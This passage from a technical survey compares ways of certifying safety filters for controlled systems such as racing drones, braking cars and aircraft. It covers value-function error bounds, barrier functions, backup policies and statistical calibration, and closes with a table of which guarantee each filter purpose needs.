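Tabbara and colleagues tested five networks on a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables, in 50 runs each. The main controller alone violated the constraints in 46% of runs. With α = 0.06, the filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The network with the largest correction had the worst result. They suggest that its filter switched so early that the safety policy had to act in states it had rarely met in training. A more cautious threshold can therefore make a filter less safe when the backup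 policy is unverified.

Their remedy is to test the whole filter on starting states drawn from the conditions of actual use. The same binomial formula then applies to complete runs, but a tight bound requires many of them. A combination of all five networks failed in 2 of 50 runs, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 12%.

Two methods from 2026 also work with closed-loop behaviour. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) addresses filters that must infer other people's intentions. It treats rare failures of that inference separately from errors in the filter. In a simulation with a vehicle and a pedestrian, it certified a less restrictive filter than the standard conformal method did.

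*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the switching threshold during operation by comparing the learned value before and after each step. It therefore doesn't assume that calibration and operation involve the same mix of states. But the guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned function classifies as unsafe, so a function that wrongly classified every state as safe would meet any such limit.

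### Certifying every state near a simulation

One simulation can also give a guarantee for infinitely many states if the designer knows how fast nearby trajectories can separate. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this to give deterministic guarantees for reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without violating the constraint on the way.

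They first train a policy with a discounted value function. Along a trajectory x₀, x₁, and so on, it scores arrival at step t as

min { γᵗ r(x_t), the minimum of γ^s ℓ(x_s) for s from 0 to t },

where r is positive inside the target. The value is the best score over all arrival times, under the best control and the worst disturbance. Discounting cannot change the sign of a score, so the value is positive exactly where the system can reach the target safely.

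The certificate does not depend on how well the network has learned this function. Li and colleagues simulate the learned policy from a state x̄₀ without disturbance and record the controls. They then ask how far the system could stray if it started up to ε_x away and met disturbances of size up to ε_d while applying the same controls. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor L and adds at most L_d·ε_d, the deviation after t steps is at most

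Δ_t = Lᵗε_x + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1))·L_d·ε_d.

The constraint margin ℓ and the target function r are also Lipschitz, with constants L_c and L_r. If, for some step t, ℓ(x̄_s) − L_cΔ_s is positive at every step s up to t and r(x̄_t) − L_rΔ_t is also positive, then every state within ε_x of x̄₀ can reach the target safely. When this test passes, the certificate is valid even if the policy is poor, though a poor policy fails the test more often.

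A second test replaces these worst-case rates with a sequence of convex optimisation problems called second-order cone programs. It takes longer but can certify more states. Both tests assume an accurate model, valid limits on the rates of change, and disturbances within the stated bound.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a 12-variable race between two small drones and a 10-variable highway problem. From randomly sampled states that the learned value function marked as successful, the policy succeeded 88.9% of the time in the drone race and 99.2% on the highway. It always succeeded from states certified by the cone programs. In hardware tests, the drone overtook its opponent from all 50 certified starting states, excluding a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to weak batteries or position-sensor failures.

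The tests ran about ten times a second, which is fast enough to check the neighbourhood of the current state during flight. Certifying a whole region in advance is much harder, because the certified balls must cover all of it. In 12 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 1 would take at least 700 billion balls of radius 0.1.

The horizon is also short, at 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway. With L = 1.05, an initial deviation doubles in 15 steps, quadruples in 30 and grows 130-fold in 100.

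*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this growth by replacing Δ_t with the largest deviation seen at each step across simulations of 158 random pairs of nearby states in the drone race. The certificate is then statistical again. With ε = 0.1, a randomly sampled state has at most a 10% probability of being both certified and unsafe. If the certified region held only a tenth of the sampled states, every certified state could be unsafe without violating the bound. The proof also bounds the deviation at each step separately, although the certificate requires all the bounds to hold at once.

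During flight, a second test samples states near the edge of the certified region and expands the region to include areas where every simulation succeeds. Smith and colleagues state that neither probability applies to the states the drone visits. They use the certificates to decide when to use the learned policy and when to switch to a planner. This combination had a higher success rate than the alternatives in 500 simulated races, but it took an average of 126 milliseconds to compute each step, longer than the 100-millisecond control interval.

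A system can also become unsafe after it reaches the target. In the drone race, the drone reaches the target when it is ahead of the opponent, faster than it and lined up with the gate, but it can lose any of these advantages a moment later. Smith and colleagues therefore switch to the planner once the drone reaches the target, but they have no certificate for what happens after that. A designer can close this gap by choosing a target that is invariant under a known controller, like the braking car's stopping region.

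## What a conservative safety filter needs

An invariant region with a known controller is also the basis of the simplest safety filter. All filters check the main controller's action before it takes effect. They differ in what they do when the check fails, and that determines which guarantee the safety proof needs.

### Switching to a fixed backup policy

Clement and colleagues use a model to predict the state that the main controller's action would produce. If W is non-negative there, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it applies a fixed backup policy π. Suppose the system starts in the claimed set of W:

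1. If the filter allows the action, the next state is in the claimed set, because the filter has checked it.
2. If the filter applies π, the next state is in the claimed set, because π never leaves that set.
3. By induction, the system stays in the claimed set for ever, and by containment it never violates the constraint.

The proof uses containment and policy invariance. It does not use V*, and it uses only the sign of W. If the filter predicts the next state with the true dynamics, errors in a fitted model of the backup affect only step 2.

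Outside the claimed set, π has no guarantee, so Yang and colleagues call a next state there "possibly unsafe". The filter must reject any action that leads to such a state, even if the action is harmless.

A filter can also simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation instead of using a learned function. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three such designs in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. One design, model predictive shielding, simulates the main controller for one control interval and then the backup policy for a fixed time. It allows the main controller's action if this trajectory satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in a small terminal set that the system never leaves under the backup policy. The checked backup manoeuvre is still available after the interval, so the proof requires invariance only for the terminal set, plus an accurate simulation.

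Kim and colleagues point out that these filters judge safety by the backup manoeuvre, although the main controller may be safe by itself. Suppose the car in the braking example approaches the wall at 4 metres per second. Its main controller would brake fully from 9 metres away and stop 1 metre short of the wall. The backup policy brakes at half strength and needs 16 metres to stop, so model predictive shielding overrides the main controller about 16 metres from the wall.

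Another of the three designs, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment when the filter could still switch to the backup. If it searches at least four and a half seconds ahead, the main controller can do most of its own braking before the switch, so gatekeeper does not intervene. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper intervenes only in states where model predictive shielding would too.

### Correcting the action as little as possible

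Switching between two controllers tends to make the motion jerky. A smoother filter picks the admissible control closest to the one that the main controller requests, subject to a limit on how fast a barrier function B may fall:

minimise ‖u − u_main‖² subject to ∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)).

Here α is the increasing function from the definition of a control barrier function, often α(B) = γB with a positive constant γ. If the dynamics are linear in u and each control has fixed limits, this optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents barrier functions as the safety counterpart of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability.

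With α(B) = γB, the constraint keeps B from falling faster than exponentially, so after t seconds B is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value. If B starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, and the system stays safe because the set where B ≥ 0 contains no failure states.

The quadratic program must have a solution at every state of the claimed set, which is the barrier condition for control barrier functions. This is stricter than control invariance, because a suitable action must exist inside the set as well as at its edge. Vertovec and colleagues therefore verify the condition over the whole claimed set and with the actual control limits. A certificate that passes Yang and colleagues' two checks may not satisfy this condition. Those checks allow W to drop from 5 to 0.1 in one step of π, since both values are non-negative, but a quadratic program with a small γ would forbid it.

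The usual theorem also requires the control law to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the control changes at a limited rate as the state changes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program produces such a control law. The requirement can fail even in very simple systems. Hirsch and colleagues, in work on viscosity barrier functions, consider a point that can move along a line only at velocity −1 or +1 and must stay between −1 and 1. The function 1 − x² satisfies the barrier condition, but a continuous control law must always choose the same velocity, so the point eventually leaves the interval.

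### How value functions fit the barrier condition

V* over an infinite horizon satisfies the barrier condition wherever it has a gradient, because the best control never lets it fall. For the braking car, the constraint with B = V* and α(B) = γB becomes

u ≤ −1 + γV*/v, for v > 0.

At the edge of the safe set, V* is zero and the car must brake fully. With γ = 1, a car moving at 2 metres per second that could stop 1 metre short of the wall must brake at half strength or more. With γ = 0, the car must brake fully whenever it moves towards the wall, however far away the wall is.

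The certificate p − v² gives u ≤ −1/2 + γW/(2v), so half-strength braking is enough at the edge of its smaller set. The function with the fine ripple in speed fails because, at speeds where its gradient in v is zero, the constraint becomes −v ≥ −γW, which no control can satisfy at the edge, where W is zero.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, build the permitted rate of fall into the value function. With no disturbance, their control barrier-value function is

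B_γ(t, x) = max over controls of the minimum of e^(γ(s − t)) ℓ(x(s)) for s between t and T.

The exponential factor is positive, so B_γ has the same sign as the finite-horizon V*, and its claimed set is exactly the set of states from which the system can stay safe until the deadline. The factor also grows with time, which means that the margin can shrink at the relative rate γ without lowering the value. B_γ solves

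min{ℓ − B_γ, D_tB_γ + H(x, D_xB_γ) + γB_γ} = 0, with B_γ(T, x) = ℓ(x).

Setting γ = 0 gives the usual Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Choi and colleagues prove that a quadratic program based on B_γ has a solution wherever B_γ has a gradient, including under a bounded disturbance.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator with a disturbance. The filter was too restrictive for the system to reach its target with γ = 0 and γ = 0.2, but the system reached it with γ = 0.5. In a second test, a steered car reached its goal with a smoother control signal than under a switching filter. They also describe the switching filter as sensitive to errors in the computed gradient.

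The choice of horizon also mattered. With the infinite-horizon V* as the barrier function, the car stayed safe but could not reach its goal. The finite-horizon function allowed the car to reach the goal because this function only had to guarantee safety until the deadline.

V* often has kinks, where the ordinary barrier condition is undefined. Hirsch and colleagues call a continuous function h a viscosity control barrier function if, at every state where h is positive, every smooth function that touches h from above satisfies the barrier inequality. At a sharp peak, many smooth functions touch h from above, and each must satisfy the inequality. In the funnel example, where a vehicle cannot slow down, this test rejects the ridge that an almost-everywhere check would miss.

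They prove that the functions that pass are exactly the continuous functions that give the safety guarantee of a barrier function. For α(h) = γh, the guarantee is that from any state with h > 0 and for any θ below 1, some control keeps h above θe^(−γt) times its starting value. The factor θ is necessary because there may be no best control, only controls that get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

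Hirsch and colleagues also prove that viscosity barrier functions are value functions, but for a different problem, in which h, with its negative values set to zero, replaces the margin ℓ. The barrier-value function then equals h for every horizon. For example, full braking never lowers the certificate p − v², so if p − v² were the margin, the lowest margin from now on would always be the current one. The certificate is therefore the exact value function for the margin p − v², but it is up to 8 metres too low for the real margin p. The result therefore does not bound the distance between a barrier function and V*.

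Jang and Xiao show that subsolutions can also be used in a quadratic program without retraining. At every claimed state, the best control keeps a subsolution's rate of change at or above zero, which meets the program's minimum of −γW. A small γ makes the filter intervene early and gently, and a large γ makes it behave like a switch. But their trained network violates the subsolution inequality at a small share of states, so the program is not guaranteed to have a solution at every state.

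### Overriding with the greedy control

A filter without a separate backup policy can override the main controller with the control that maximises the value function. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes such a filter in discrete time. It allows an action if V* is non-negative at the next state under the worst disturbance, and otherwise chooses the control that maximises this worst-case value. From any truly safe state, at least one control leads to another truly safe state, so the maximising control does too.

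This proof requires V* to be exact. Rober and colleagues compute it on a grid and use the filter to protect a simulated aircraft that estimates its position on a runway from camera images. Because an attacker may have altered the images, their full method considers every position that the true image could indicate, and its proof needs extra assumptions about V* near the boundary. They suggest using learned value functions to scale up, but these would not be exact, so the proof would no longer apply.

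If W is only within ε of V*, picking the control with the highest W at the next state can lose up to 2ε of true value at each step, even without a disturbance, as in the braking example. A system that starts with a true value of V₀ is therefore guaranteed to stay safe for only V₀/(2ε) steps. With V₀ = 1 metre and ε = 1 centimetre, this is 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second. A control based on the gradient of W lacks even this guarantee, as the crash in the braking example showed.

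A lower bound on the residual is enough for safety, because it limits how fast W can fall under its own greedy control. CARe uses a bound on the residual to certify the greedy control until the deadline. *ConDR* applies the same argument to a network built so that its output never exceeds the margin. If the residual is at least −δ everywhere, raising the threshold from 0 to δT excludes every unsafe state.

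In its experiments, *ConDR* estimates δ statistically from 200,000 sampled points, so that with 99.9% confidence the violation stays below δ on 99% of the domain. With a one-second horizon, δ was 0.004 for two aircraft with three relative state variables and 0.158 for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. The remaining 1% of the domain can contain larger violations, so δ is not a proven bound and the shifted set is not certified.

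Training can also leave room for errors in the dynamics model. *ConDR* aims for a residual of at least ε instead of zero. If the network meets that target everywhere, it remains a subsolution for any system whose Hamiltonian differs from the model's by at most ε. The two-aircraft simulations made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed was about as large as ε, then rose. But a larger ε made the learned unsafe region less accurate.

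### Labelling states

Some monitors take no action and only label the current state for an operator or another program. The two useful labels need opposite bounds.

Labeling a state "safe" means that V* is non-negative there, so justifying the label requires a lower bound on V*. If V* ≥ W − ε, the monitor can apply the label wherever W ≥ ε. An invariance certificate also justifies the label throughout its claimed set. A single successful simulation justifies it for the current state, but only for the length of the simulation and only if the model is exact.

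A state is "doomed" if no control can prevent a violation. A drone might use this label to decide when to open a parachute. The label requires an upper bound, V* ≤ W + ε, and applies wherever W < −ε. An invariance certificate is not enough, since a negative W means only that the state lies outside one particular set. In the braking example, a valid certificate equals −120 at a state from which the car can just stop in time. Failed simulations are not enough either, because some untried control might have worked.

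Rober and colleagues note that with a disturbance, a negative V* implies only that some sequence of disturbances can force a violation, but the actual wind may be milder.

A finite-horizon bound is enough to label a state unsafe, because a system that must violate the constraint within the next five seconds must also violate it over any longer horizon. The same bound can't show that a state is safe beyond its horizon, since a system that can satisfy the constraint for five seconds may be forced to violate it in the sixth.

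### What a value-error bound adds

Containment and invariance place no lower limit on the size of the claimed set, but a value-error bound does. If |W − V*| ≤ ε at every state and the filter admits a state when W ≥ ε, then it admits every state where V* ≥ 2ε.

- Every admitted state is truly safe, because V* ≥ W − ε ≥ 0.
- Every state with V* ≥ 2ε is admitted, because W ≥ V* − ε ≥ ε.

The filter can therefore exclude a truly safe state only if its true value is below 2ε. If W is known to lie between V* − ε and V*, the threshold can stay at zero and the filter admits every state with V* ≥ ε. The exact solution of the problem on which *ConDR* trains has this property, with ε multiplied by the remaining time, but there is no proof that the trained network does.

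For the braking car, a value-error bound of ε metres guarantees a share (1 − ε/4)^1.5 of the truly safe area. This share is 91% for a bound of 25 centimetres and 65% for a bound of 1 metre. The bound would have to be below about 0.8 metres to guarantee more than the 71% that the certificate p − v² covers.

The guarantee can also apply to no states. For the unstable system ẋ = x + u described earlier, ε is at least 0.75 for any continuous network, and V* never exceeds 1, so no state satisfies V* ≥ 2ε.

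Where a tight bound exists, its main advantage is that it applies to every state. A certificate can cover 97% of the safe states and still exclude the doorway that a robot has to use. If the robot can drive through the middle of a doorway and meets nothing closer on the other side, V* is half the spare width. With ε = 0.25 metres, the filter is guaranteed to admit every state on that path if the doorway is at least a metre wider than the robot. Admitting a state does not supply a safe control, so the filter also needs a backup that works from those states.

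A value-error bound can also be used to estimate how much of the true safe set another method's certified set covers. The true safe set contains {W ≥ ε} and lies inside {W ≥ −ε}, so comparing the certified set with both gives upper and lower limits on that share. For the braking car, if W happened to equal V* but the proven ε were 0.25 metres, the comparison would show that the set certified by p − v² covers between 68% and 74% of the safe area.

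### Cheaper evidence of size

A filter's safety depends on a proof, but how much it excludes can be estimated statistically, for example with the true feasible rate. With the 100,000 samples that Clement and colleagues used, the rate's sampling error is below one percentage point unless safe states fill only a small part of the state space. However, the rate does not measure any loss caused by the backup policy itself.

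Comparison with a grid solution removes that weakness in low dimensions. Jang and Xiao evaluated their steered-car network this way, and Kim and colleagues did the same with their backup filters for a double integrator moving in a plane, which has four state variables. The grid solution also has numerical errors, but here they affect only an estimate of performance. Jang and Xiao report that a grid solver solves a three-variable problem in tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

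CARe took hours to certify a loose bound for a system with two variables. Certified bounds for reachability therefore exist mainly where a grid comparison takes little compute, and a designer who has an invariance certificate currently gains little from adding such a bound. This would change if verifiers could bound the error for systems too large for a grid, where the only alternative is sampled rates, which cannot rule out a blocked doorway.

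### When too much caution causes collisions

The size of the claimed set matters for safety as well as performance, because every proof above assumes that the system starts inside it. *ConDR* includes an extreme example from the two-aircraft problem, in which a network trained only with a penalty for overstating safety classified every state as unsafe. The network was perfectly conservative by the usual measures, since it never exceeded the true value and satisfied the subsolution inequality at every sampled state.

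The aircraft collided in 35% of runs with this filter and in 18% with no filter, although every run started from a truly safe state. The filter overrode the main controller from the start with a greedy control, which had no guarantee because the claimed safe set was empty. The complete *ConDR* method, which adds terms to keep the set from collapsing, had no collisions in the same test.

Raising the threshold of an inaccurate network also makes the filter intervene more often. In the *ConDR* comparison, the two baseline methods needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to reach zero collisions on this problem, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than *ConDR* did at a threshold of zero.

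A system can also leave the region covered by the proof during operation, as Clement and colleagues' racing car does when the corridor narrows. A larger claimed set makes this less likely, but a filter still needs a plan for states outside it.

### Guarantees by purpose

In the table, "distance to V*" means a bound on the value error, and every row assumes an accurate model.

| Purpose | Guarantee needed | Guarantee not needed |
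|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fixed backup policy | Containment, and invariance under that policy | Distance to V* |
| Simulate the backup during operation | A terminal set inside the constraint that the backup never leaves | Any learned value function |
| Correct the action with a quadratic program | Containment, and the barrier condition at every claimed state | Distance to V* |
| Override with the greedy control until a deadline | A lower limit on the residual and an upper limit on W at the deadline | An upper limit on the residual |
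| Label a state safe | A lower bound on V*, or an invariance certificate | An upper bound on V* |
| Label a state doomed | An upper bound on V* | Invariance |
| Ensure that the filter admits every state with V* ≥ 2ε | An upper bound V* ≤ W + ε, with the threshold at ε | Invariance |
| Estimate how much of the safe set a filter admits | None: samples or a grid comparison are enough | A proven value-error bound |
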